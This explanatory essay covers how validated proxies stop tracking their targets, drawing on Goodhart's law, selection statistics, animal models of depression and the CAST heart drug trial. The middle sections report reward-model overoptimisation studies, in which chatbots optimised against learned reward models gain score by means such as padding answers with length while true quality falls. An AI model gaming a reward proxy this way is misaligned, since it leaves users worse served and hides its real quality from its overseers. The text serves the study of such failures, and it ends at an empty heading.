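# When a validated proxy stops predicting progress on the real target

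## Proxies, targets and controls

Researchers often cannot measure the outcome they want to improve directly, or can do so only after years and at great expense. They then use a proxy, a measure that stands in for that outcome and lets them choose between methods now. One long-running example is the forced swim test, used in the search for antidepressants. A researcher puts a mouse or rat in a tank of water too deep to stand in and times how long it floats without moving over five or six minutes. The test dates from 1977, and most antidepressants already in use shorten the floating, as *Selecting an Appropriate Animal Model of Depression* notes. In 2021 Emily Trunnell and Constança Carvalho reviewed 109 compounds that 15 large drug companies had put through the test. It seemed to have predicted an antidepressant effect in people for only three of them, none of which was approved as a treatment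 for depression. The result is less convincing because Trunnell works for PETA, the animal-rights group that announced the review (PETA, 2021), and because only 28% of the compounds had ever reached the stage where anyone looked for such an effect in humans, so most had no chance to succeed.

A research programme's target is the outcome it wants to improve, which in this example is relief from depression in people. The proxy is the time an animal spends floating. Researchers check a proxy by running it on controls, which are cases whose right answer they already know. An established antidepressant is a positive control, which should score well, and an injection of salt water is a negative control, which should not. Validation is evidence that a proxy behaves as it should on a stated set of cases, and applying it to other cases requires a further argument. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026),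 a study of how to pick proxies for product experiments, reports mixed results from applying a choice made in one product area to another, though one direction of that comparison rested on only 78 experiments. A gain is the improvement of one method over another, and inferring a gain on the target from a gain on the proxy requires evidence that the two are connected.

### Three meanings of "validated"

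People who call a proxy validated may mean any of three things. The weakest is separation, which means the proxy tells good cases from bad ones, such as antidepressants from salt water. Ranking is a stronger claim, that among methods which all work to some degree, the better ones score higher. The third is that the proxy tracks gains, so whenever researchers change a method and the proxy improves, the target improves too, either because one causes the other or because the two move together.

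Controls usually show only whether a proxy can separate very different cases, such as salt water and a drug that psychiatrists have prescribed for decades. If the swim test tells them apart, it responds to something that antidepressants have and salt water lacks. That does not show whether a compound that halves the floating time helps more patients than one that cuts it by a third, or whether a chemist who adjusts a molecule until mice float less has made a better antidepressant. Positive controls are also existing drugs, so none resembles a drug that works in a new way, which is what the programme hopes to find.

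Part of the dispute over the swim test seems to arise because the two sides are assessing different claims. *Next-Generation Psychedelic Drug Development* credits the test with good predictive validity and points out that SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant, reverse the immobility that stress causes in animals. That evidence concerns how well the test separates known drugs, while Trunnell and Carvalho asked about new ones, so both sides could be right.

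Health questionnaires raise the same problem. The McMaster framework, which *How discriminating are discriminative instruments?* summarises, sorts these instruments by purpose. Discriminative instruments quantify differences between people, predictive ones classify people against an outside criterion, and evaluative ones measure change over time, typically the effect of a treatment. These purposes match the three claims above only loosely, but each also needs its own evidence, and an instrument for measuring treatment effects has to be sensitive to change. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* describes an expert panel's sharper distinction, in which validity concerns a single score and responsiveness concerns a change in score. Under these definitions, researchers have to test predictions about changes as well as levels.

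*proxymate* (2026), which presents a toolkit for checking proxies in online experiments, separates checks on individual units (such as a single user) from checks on whether proxy and target stay related across past experiments. For targets that take a long time to appear, it mainly recommends the checks across past experiments. A record of how each earlier change affected both measures is one of the most direct kinds of evidence about gains. Many fields have no such record because they adopted a proxy to avoid the cost of measuring the target.

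### Goodhart's law

The best-known remark about proxies that stop working came from the economist Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation (the target) but had no direct means of doing so, so they tried to steer the money supply (the proxy). Money can be counted in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far shown the steadiest relation to incomes, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, partly because of the oil shock and other disturbances. In a first-person account that the blog post *Goodhart's law* (2018) reproduces, Goodhart recalls being struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen to steer by. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he proposed as a law that "any observed statistical regularity" would "tend to collapse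 once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He describes this as a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Most people know a shorter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article on audit in British universities. McIntyre (2000) traces the restatement back through an essay Keith Hoskin published in 1996. Strathern had examinations in mind, where the more everyone expects an upper-second degree, the less that grade distinguishes one student from another.

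Davies argues in *goodhart as epistemologist* that the change of wording lost something. Goodhart spoke of a regularity, meaning a relation between a quantity policymakers could move and one they cared about. The popular sentence mentions only one quantity, which wrongly suggests that aiming at any number spoils it. A thermostat both measures and controls the temperature of a room, and its reading stays good. Anyone trying to eliminate smallpox can likewise count cases of smallpox. Davies concludes that policy should aim at the thing itself, which is sound advice for those who can measure it. For a research programme that cannot, the relation at risk is between a method's score on the proxy and its effect on the target. The score itself may stay perfectly accurate, as it does when the mice really do float less.

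### Four kinds of failure

Goodhart's line doesn't give a mechanism for the failure, but Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their basic set-up, a decision-maker has a goal G but can see only a proxy M, and keeps the options whose M reaches some threshold c. In research, the options are methods, and the threshold is the score a method needs for people to publish, fund or build on it.

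Regressional failure arises because the proxy M equals the goal G plus noise, which is everything in the score unrelated to the goal. An option with a very high M probably has a high G, but its noise has probably also raised its score, so its G will be lower than its M. A team that tries fifty versions of a method and reports the best score can expect part of the lead to disappear on a second run. This affects every inexact measure. It is the mildest kind of failure in the simple model, since the selected options are still better on average than the rest.

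Extremal failure comes from pushing the proxy past the range in which anyone checked it. The original relation may have been a simplification that fitted ordinary cases, as a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve. Or the relation itself may change outside that range, as a wind gauge can read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. For example, a formula that scores readability by the length of words and sentences works well enough on newspaper articles, but it also gives top scores to the output of a program that strings together three-letter words.

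Causal failure can occur even when the proxy's values are not extreme. A proxy and a goal may be correlated because a third factor causes both, or because one leads to the other through an intermediate step. A researcher who intervenes at the wrong point can then change the proxy without changing the goal. For example, a drug that only made mice restless would reduce the time they spend floating in the forced swim test without treating depression.

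Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a company might obtain the questions in a public test and train its product on them before entering, which raises its rank without improving the product. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect" in this category. The name comes from a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them.

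*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies cases by how much harm follows, rather than by cause. In the weak case, the proxy and goal stop correlating as optimisation continues, so further effort on the proxy may bring no progress. In the strong case, the goal sinks to its worst value. In the benign case, the correlation disappears but the goal keeps rising. A fall in correlation therefore makes the proxy a worse guide, but does not by itself prove harm.

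### Selection without cheating

Only the adversarial kind of proxy failure requires someone to game the measure. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) base their account of proxy failure across many fields on this point. They open with a case of deliberate gaming. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for dead rats, and then for rat tails alone. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, and some residents bred rats for the money. But John and colleagues find the same structure in cases that involve no intent. Peahens choose mates by plumage, which stands in for the quality of the offspring. Brains use dopamine signals as a stand-in for value, and addictive drugs raise the signal directly.

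John and colleagues argue that pressure towards failure arises when something rewards or selects on the basis of the proxy, and the system is complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that do not serve the goal. Blind variation is then enough, because some variant will eventually raise the proxy easily and selection will keep it. They concede that no one has yet rigorously tested their hypothesis that more complex systems are more prone to this.

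Their list includes science, where publication metrics are the proxy for good research, and the argument applies equally to measures within a single field. Suppose a hundred groups each try an idea, the groups whose idea raised the score publish it, and next year's groups build on the published ideas. Nobody has cheated, and everyone may sincerely care about the target. But the community as a whole has applied Manheim and Garrabrant's threshold and kept whatever raises the score, regardless of how it does so.

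This pressure does not always make a proxy fail, however. John and colleagues stress that divergence is often partial and that other forces can limit it. A sales department that inflates its revenue figures can mislead its managers for a while, but the firm still has to survive in a market. Some biological signals are hard to fake because the goal itself produces them. Proxies probably do worst where nothing external checks them against the goal. In *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science*, a reply about psychological measurement, Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024) add that making a proxy easier to read can make it less faithful, which is a problem for any field that relies on a single number.

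### The vocabulary of machine learning

Machine learning researchers normally select methods by their scores on a proxy. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of a problem to solve, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a scoring rule, and a public table that ranks the entries. It also describes an "iron rule" of the field, that a new algorithm gains acceptance largely by beating the best existing score. A baseline is a simpler method that a new one has to beat. If an elaborate technique gets 80% and counting keywords gets 79%, the elaborate technique has added one percentage point. A held-out test is data, or a whole benchmark, that nobody used while developing the method.

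Chatbots run on language models, which are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. As a model processes an input, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. To find out what information the activations contain, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one property, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations alone. They can also train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few components, hoping that each component means something.

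A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the quality it is named for. When there is no perfect measure to compare it with, researchers gather indirect evidence. *A review of the psychometric performance of the EQ-5D* lists the usual kinds: groups known to differ should get different scores, which is a form of validation on controls; the score should correlate with other measures of the same thing; and it should not correlate with measures of unrelated things. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied the two correlation checks to 56 benchmarks and 53 language models. They used rank correlation, which measures how similarly two benchmarks order the same models, on a scale from -1 to 1. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, correlated more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval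 0.07 to 0.23). This may be because poor reasoning can lead to the same wrong answers as bias. If a question asks which of two gym-goers is strong and the text gives no clue, a model may pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, fitted its own label far better than any alternative Desai and colleagues tried. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that a benchmark that makes a poor general label can still be useful for detecting the effect of a particular change, so construct validity is not a yes-or-no property.

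Selection on a benchmark can also serve a field well for years. ImageNet, a collection of photographs that programs must sort into 1,000 classes, was the main yardstick of progress in image recognition, and the best error rate on it fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Because researchers had been adapting their methods to the same evaluation images throughout, Recht and colleagues collected new images in 2019 by the original procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on them, but the order of the models stayed the same. Salaudeen and Hardt later trained six well-known algorithms on a different image collection and found gains similar to those on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude from such evidence that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but only much weaker claims about how often a model will be wrong elsewhere. Small differences between models are less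 reliable. The gaps shrank when experts relabelled the images and allowed several correct answers for each.

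## Why a proxy that passes its controls can stop predicting gains

On ImageNet, small gaps between models proved less reliable than large ones. Much of the reason is arithmetic and applies to almost any proxy. Researchers validate a measure on controls that lie far apart, then use it to choose between methods that lie close together. They also try many methods and keep the top scorer. Both habits weaken the link between a gain on the proxy and a gain on the target, even if the proxy works exactly as it did during validation. Performance on the target falls only if the proxy has some further fault.

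### Range restriction

Entrance exams have the same problem. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* gives the example of Austrian medical schools, which admit students solely on an exam, so nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done. The admitted students all have high scores, and because those scores differ so little, the exam predicts later performance less well among them than it would among all applicants. Statisticians call this range restriction and express its severity as a ratio u, the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of scores in the narrow group divided by that in the wide group. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* explains that the more severe the restriction, the further the observed correlation falls below the correlation in the wide group.

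The size of the drop follows in a few steps. Put the proxy P and the target T on scales where each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the controls, and let r be their correlation. Then T = rP + e, where e is everything about the target that the proxy misses, and e has variance 1 − r². Now take a group of competing methods whose proxy scores have a standard deviation of only u. The part of the target that the proxy explains shrinks to a variance of r²u², while the unexplained part stays at 1 − r². The correlation within this group is therefore

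r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose the proxy correlates at 0.9 with the target across the controls, and the competing methods are a fifth as spread out as the controls. The correlation among the methods is then 0.18 / √0.2224, or about 0.38. If scores are normally distributed, the proxy ranks 86% of randomly chosen pairs correctly at a correlation of 0.9 but 62% at 0.38, compared with 50% by chance.

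| Correlation across the controls | Among methods half as spread out | A fifth as spread out | A tenth as spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The formula assumes that the proxy and target are linearly related and that the unexplained variation is the same size everywhere. Real cases can violate these assumptions. Closely related methods may share most of their errors, which cancel when researchers compare the methods, so the proxy does better than the formula predicts. The proxy does worse than predicted if a new kind of method introduces errors that did not appear in any of the controls.

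The opposite mistake, also common, is to dismiss a proxy because it barely ranks the leading methods, when it may still be good at weeding out useless ones. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt on the "time-honoured fallacy" of judging an entrance exam by how well it ranks the people it admitted. An exam with a weak correlation among admitted students could still have done an excellent job of keeping weaker applicants out.

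### Picking the best of many

Suppose a research group tries n methods and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If proxy and target scores are jointly normal (both follow a bell curve and a straight line relates them), each method's target score equals r' times its proxy score plus noise. Here r' is the correlation among the candidates, and both scores are measured in standard deviations from the candidates' mean. Because the group selected on the proxy alone, the winner's noise averages zero, so its expected lead on the target is r' times its lead on the proxy.

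The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the proxy's correlation with the target is 0.38, the candidate with the best proxy score has an expected lead of about 0.96 standard deviations on the target. For the best of 10, the expected leads are 1.54 on the proxy and 0.59 on the target, and for the best of 1,000 they are 3.24 and 1.24. Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds less than the one before, and the lead on the target is always about 62% smaller than the lead on the proxy. But as long as the correlation is positive, selecting from more candidates still raises the target on average. In this example, the best of 100 on the proxy is worse than the average candidate on the target about 15% of the time.

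*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* extends this result to cases where the proxy's error is related to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi again treat the proxy as the goal plus an error, and let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. If both are normally distributed, then among options whose proxy exceeds a high threshold m, the average goal is approximately m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). This average keeps rising with m if the goal varies more than the error, but the correlation between proxy and goal within that group shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/m.

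The correlation shrinks because of range restriction again, since the top scorers bunch together. With an overall correlation of 0.9, the correlation among the top 1% by proxy is about 0.54. This case is benign because choosing by the proxy still serves the goal. The formula allows the goal to fall if a + c is negative. But a + c is also the covariance between proxy and goal across all options, so such a proxy would be negatively correlated with the goal from the start, and any reasonable set of controls should reveal this. Under normal distributions, selecting on a proxy that passes representative controls can bring smaller gains than expected but should not make the goal worse.

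### Heavy-tailed errors

If the target and the proxy's error are both normally distributed, a very high proxy score usually reflects both a good method and a large error. But if only the error has a heavy tail, nearly every extreme score comes from an extreme error. A tail is heavy when the chance of an extreme value falls off more slowly than any exponential curve.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes several combinations of goal and error distributions. In one, the goal's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows a power law, which is heavy-tailed. The error is small enough that the proxy and the goal have an overall correlation above 0.9999. Selecting by the proxy helps at first, but as the threshold rises, the expected goal peaks, drops sharply and returns to 0.5, the expected value for an option picked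 at random. Above a certain threshold, an option can qualify only if its error is large, and the power law is so flat in that range that a poor option is almost as likely as a good one to have a large enough error.

For errors of this type, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. If the overall correlation is ρ, picking a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) risks making the goal worse. That share is about half at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99, and picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The limit does not apply to every distribution of the goal and the error. When the goal also followed a power law, but with a thinner tail than the error's, it began to get worse only under far more extreme selection. When the goal had the heavier tail, the proxy became an excellent guide to the goal among the top-scoring options. A field in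 which a few methods are vastly better than the rest can therefore find them with quite a noisy measure. With exponential errors, which lie on the border between light and heavy tails, an evenly spread goal levelled off and did not fall.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general versions of these results. If the error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected target returns to its unselected average as selection gets ever harder. If an independent error has a light enough tail and the target has no upper limit, the expected target grows without limit. Heavy tails can therefore erase a gain, but they cannot push the expected target below its unselected average as long as the error is independent, because a better option is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass the threshold.

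### Errors that depend on the target

If a proxy's errors depend on the target, the target can stop improving even when the errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is right on average at every level of the target, with normal errors for middling options (those within one standard deviation of the mean) and no errors for the rest. Only middling options can score above their true value, so as selection gets stronger, they eventually displace the excellent ones at the top of the ranking. The average target value of the selected options then ends up no more than one standard deviation above the mean.

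Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the goal falls to its minimum. The goal is never below zero, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger when the goal is smaller. Among options whose proxy exceeds m, the average goal shrinks roughly as (η/m)^(b−1), where η sets the size of the smallest errors and b is here the steepness of the error's tail. If b is 4, raising m tenfold cuts the average goal to about a thousandth of its previous value. The goal falls faster when the tail is lighter (larger b), the reverse of what happens with independent errors. If η is small, the proxy looks almost perfect on ordinary cases and would pass any control drawn from those cases.

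Checks for bias and noise may not help either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case where the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a thicker tail for worse options. In this case, the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection on the proxy gets stricter.

These constructed examples show what is possible, not what is common. A more familiar source of dependence is a method that raises the proxy in a way that bypasses the target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length in a chatbot's answers. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a scoring program that learns from people's preferences may learn to reward length. Rewarding length even helps the program agree with people on answers that nobody has tried to optimise. But a method that pads every answer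 then gains points without adding information. Controls that all date from before anyone padded answers cannot reveal this, because length and quality still go together in them. If such a method also harms the target, the target falls as the proxy rises, which medical statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrates how large the effect can be. A simple algorithm recommends content to a user, whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy estimates the user's satisfaction correctly except that it underestimates this drift. Across the algorithms they tried, proxy and goal correlated at 0.8, which many researchers would be pleased to report. Out of 100,000 versions, the best scored 56,539 on the goal, while the version that the proxy ranked first scored 986, under 2% of the best score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that such a simple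 model is not compelling evidence about practice.

### Costs the proxy leaves out

The target can also fall when the proxy has no random error but omits part of the target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several valuable attributes, only some of which count towards the proxy. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. They prove that if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, one could reduce an omitted attribute, use the freed resources for an attribute that counts, and raise the proxy further.

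Their example is a website whose total value is the sum of its advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. None of the four can go below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers leave diversity and well-being out of the proxy, as they are harder to measure. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each attribute. Maximising only revenue and engagement produces about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. A site that began with plenty of diversity and well-being would probably gain value for a while and then lose more than it had gained.

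Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which the loss has no limit. For any given level of true value, the states that reach it within the available resources must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that going ever further in one direction eventually either exhausts the resources or lowers true value below that level. The condition holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any chosen level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

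The philosopher Sven Neth raises that proviso as one of two objections to the compactness condition in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), which asks when maximising a proxy is harmful. The condition is too weak for this purpose, because it shows only that harm would follow if an omitted attribute could fall far enough, and perhaps it cannot. It is also too strong, because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can do harm in those cases too.

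Neth proposes two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, every best achievable state has at least some of an omitted attribute. Maximising the proxy then cannot reach the best state, though it may still improve on the present one. The stricter condition, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted attribute is now above its minimum, and that every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present state. If so, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing.

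Suppose value is happiness x plus beauty y, where neither can be negative and resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best total is about 6.64, with equal amounts of each. Someone who maximises happiness alone ends with no beauty and a total of about 4.25. That is a loss if they started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but a gain if they started with 2 of each, for a total of 4. The proxy and the constraint are the same in both cases, so whether the proxy does harm depends on how much of the unmeasured good there was to lose. A young field whose methods do badly on everything may gain from a crude benchmark that would hurt a mature field.

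These theorems concern the long run and do not establish when the damage begins. Neth's most practical suggestion is to stop optimizing when true value starts to fall and then look for a better proxy. This requires a way to tell whether true value is rising or falling, but not by how much.

### Over-optimised reward models

In 2022 Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how a target rises and falls as a proxy for it is optimised. They studied reward models, programs trained on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers so that they can score new ones. Developers use the score to improve a chatbot, so the score is the proxy and what people really prefer is the target. Collecting enough human judgements to trace this rise and fall would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in place of people.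 This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation.

They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, repeated training steps adjust the chatbot itself towards higher scores. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the chatbot's answers have moved from those it originally gave. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

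- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly the gold score climbs at first and β how strongly the curve bends downwards. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the score peaked at n = 20, for instance, the entire gain would be gone by about n = 10,000. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

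Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimising hard against them did less damage. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Weak evidence suggested that proxies with equal error on the validation pairs performed equally well under optimisation, whatever their size. If so, validation gives some information about how a proxy will perform under optimisation, though it does not show where the peak lies.

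Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal error cannot explain the fall in the gold score, because the gold score would then always rise with the proxy score. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which optimisation produces answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. Kwa and colleagues considered heavy-tailed error as an alternative explanation. They examined the scores that two publicly available reward models gave to thousands of texts and found mostly light tails, with one ambiguous result on random text. They conclude that the error probably depends on the target, so that answers with large errors in their favour also tend to be bad. They could not examine OpenAI's own models, whose errors may have had heavier tails.

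A similar curve appears in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula from reinforcement learning also fits how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the chatbot's answers. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was not the only bypass.

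None of this settles how hard one can safely push a given proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the achievable gain grows as the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The number of comparisons therefore sets a ceiling on the gain, and that ceiling rises very slowly. If it is proportional to the square root of the logarithm, going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 raises it by only about 41%. The peaks they measured fitted this shape closely, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better in some runs with noisy labels.

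Aouad and colleagues advise letting the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Optimising less than this misses possible gains, and optimising more risks over-optimisation. Their theory resembles the one in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), in which an agent that optimises over a very large set of outcomes is likely to do catastrophically badly. They have not yet tested their rule on human preferences or on a chatbot trained against the proxy.

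## Heart drugs that corrected the heartbeat and raised deaths

Gao and colleagues used a second reward model in place of people because human judgements cost too much. Medical researchers have sometimes paid for trials that count deaths, so they know what happened to the real target when its proxy improved. They call the proxy a surrogate endpoint or surrogate marker, and the target a clinical outcome. In one of the best-known failures, two heart drugs improved the proxy by correcting patients' heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate.

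### Extra beats as a warning sign

The lower chambers of the heart sometimes contract too early, producing an extra beat. In *Risk factors for sudden death after acute myocardial infarction*, Mukharji, Rude and colleagues followed 533 heart attack survivors for up to two years and identified ten or more extra beats an hour as a marker of risk. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, report an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death associated with the extra beats. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, notes that the link did not depend on how well the heart pumped. Many doctors therefore expected suppressing the extra beats to save lives.

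The evidence for this was thin. According to *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, beta blockers were the only drugs for irregular heartbeat that had reduced deaths after a heart attack, and they affect the body in many other ways. Trials of the other drugs had shown no significant benefit, and several had not shown even a trend toward benefit. But there were reasons to discount those results, since most of the trials were small, had not selected patients with frequent extra beats, and may have used the wrong drugs or doses.

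In 1982 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a pilot study to find better drugs. It compared four drugs with a placebo in 502 patients over a year. A drug succeeded in a patient if it cut extra beats by more than 70% and runs of consecutive extra beats by more than 90%. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010) gives the success rates as 83% for flecainide, 70% for encainide, 66% for moricizine, 52% for imipramine and 37% for the placebo. Flecainide and encainide also had fewer adverse effects than the placebo. The study had no positive control, because nobody knew of a drug that prevented deaths by suppressing extra beats. It was also too small to show any effect on deaths.

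By then the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both drugs for dangerous or troublesome heart rhythms, and Maloney describes them as extremely popular for suppressing harmless extra beats as well. In April 1989 the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The full trial, CAST, started in June 1987 at 27 centres, which planned to enrol 4,400 patients. Participants had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, with few or no symptoms from them.

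Each patient first went through a run-in, in which doctors openly tried the drugs and used a portable heart monitor to check whether one suppressed the extra beats. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the run-in, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). The investigators randomly assigned only these patients either to continue the drug that had worked or to switch to a matching placebo. Of these, 1,455 received encainide, flecainide or their placebos, and the rest received moricizine or its placebo.

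The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms in April 1989, after patients had been in the trial for an average of ten months. Their *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the first set of figures below. The final totals also appear in NEJM Journal Watch (1991).

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| **Preliminary count: patients** | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from irregular rhythm and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
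| All deaths | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| **Final count: patients** | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

In the preliminary count, patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as patients on placebo (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5). They were 3.6 times as likely to die of an irregular rhythm or have a cardiac arrest (1.7 to 8.5), the outcomes the drugs were meant to prevent. In the final count, there was about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

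Failure to suppress extra beats could not explain the deaths, because everyone in the drug arm had responded to the drugs during the run-in. In CAST and its successor, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had 0.59 times the risk of arrhythmic death of patients whose beats were hard to suppress, or 0.66 times after adjustment for other differences between them. Without a placebo group, a doctor would have seen the responders outlive the non-responders and might have credited the drugs, even though the responders were less likely to die anyway.

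Moricizine had shown no clear harm by 1989, so the investigators continued the trial with it alone. As *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains, they changed the rules to enrol patients at higher risk of serious rhythm problems, who presumably had more to gain. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who took a placebo or nothing. The investigators stopped the trial in 1991, when they estimated the chance of showing a survival benefit at under 8%.

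### Why suppressing a marker may not prevent deaths

A heart attack leaves scarred muscle, which can cause both extra beats and the chaotic rhythms that kill. If the scar explains the link between extra beats and death, the beats identify patients in danger, but suppressing the beats leaves the scar in place. This is a causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms. Adjusting for the heart's pumping strength did not remove the link, but pumping strength measures only part of the damage.

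A shared cause would explain why the drugs did not help, but not why they raised deaths. According to Maloney, a drug of this kind can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal fast rhythm, or make the heart more likely to lose its rhythm altogether when its blood supply falls. The final count only partly fits this explanation, because some of the excess deaths came from shock after another heart attack, and non-fatal rhythm problems were equally common in both arms. The investigators concluded that they did not know the mechanism. A more recent review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, attributes the deaths to scarring and a poor blood supply, and notes that only 19% of the patients had had an artery reopened by catheter and another 19% had had bypass surgery.

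Extra heartbeats also predicted death less well inside the trial than outside it. *Prevalence, characteristics and significance of ventricular premature complexes and ventricular tachycardia* (Denes, Gillis and colleagues, 1991) found that, among patients who took the drugs, those who began with more extra beats were more likely to die, but it found no such relation in the placebo group. Range restriction may be part of the reason, since every patient in the trial had frequent extra beats that a drug could suppress. With only 26 deaths on placebo, the trial could also have missed a real relation.

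Fleming and DeMets think that when surrogates fail, it is usually because the treatment also has unintended effects. They cite an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, roughly as the surrogate would suggest, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. In other cases, the treatment changes the surrogate without producing the benefit it normally indicates. A four-year trial gave sodium fluoride or a placebo to 202 women with osteoporosis. Fluoride raised the density of their lower spines by 35%, but the new bone was brittle, and the women who took fluoride had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 on placebo.

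### Prentice's criteria

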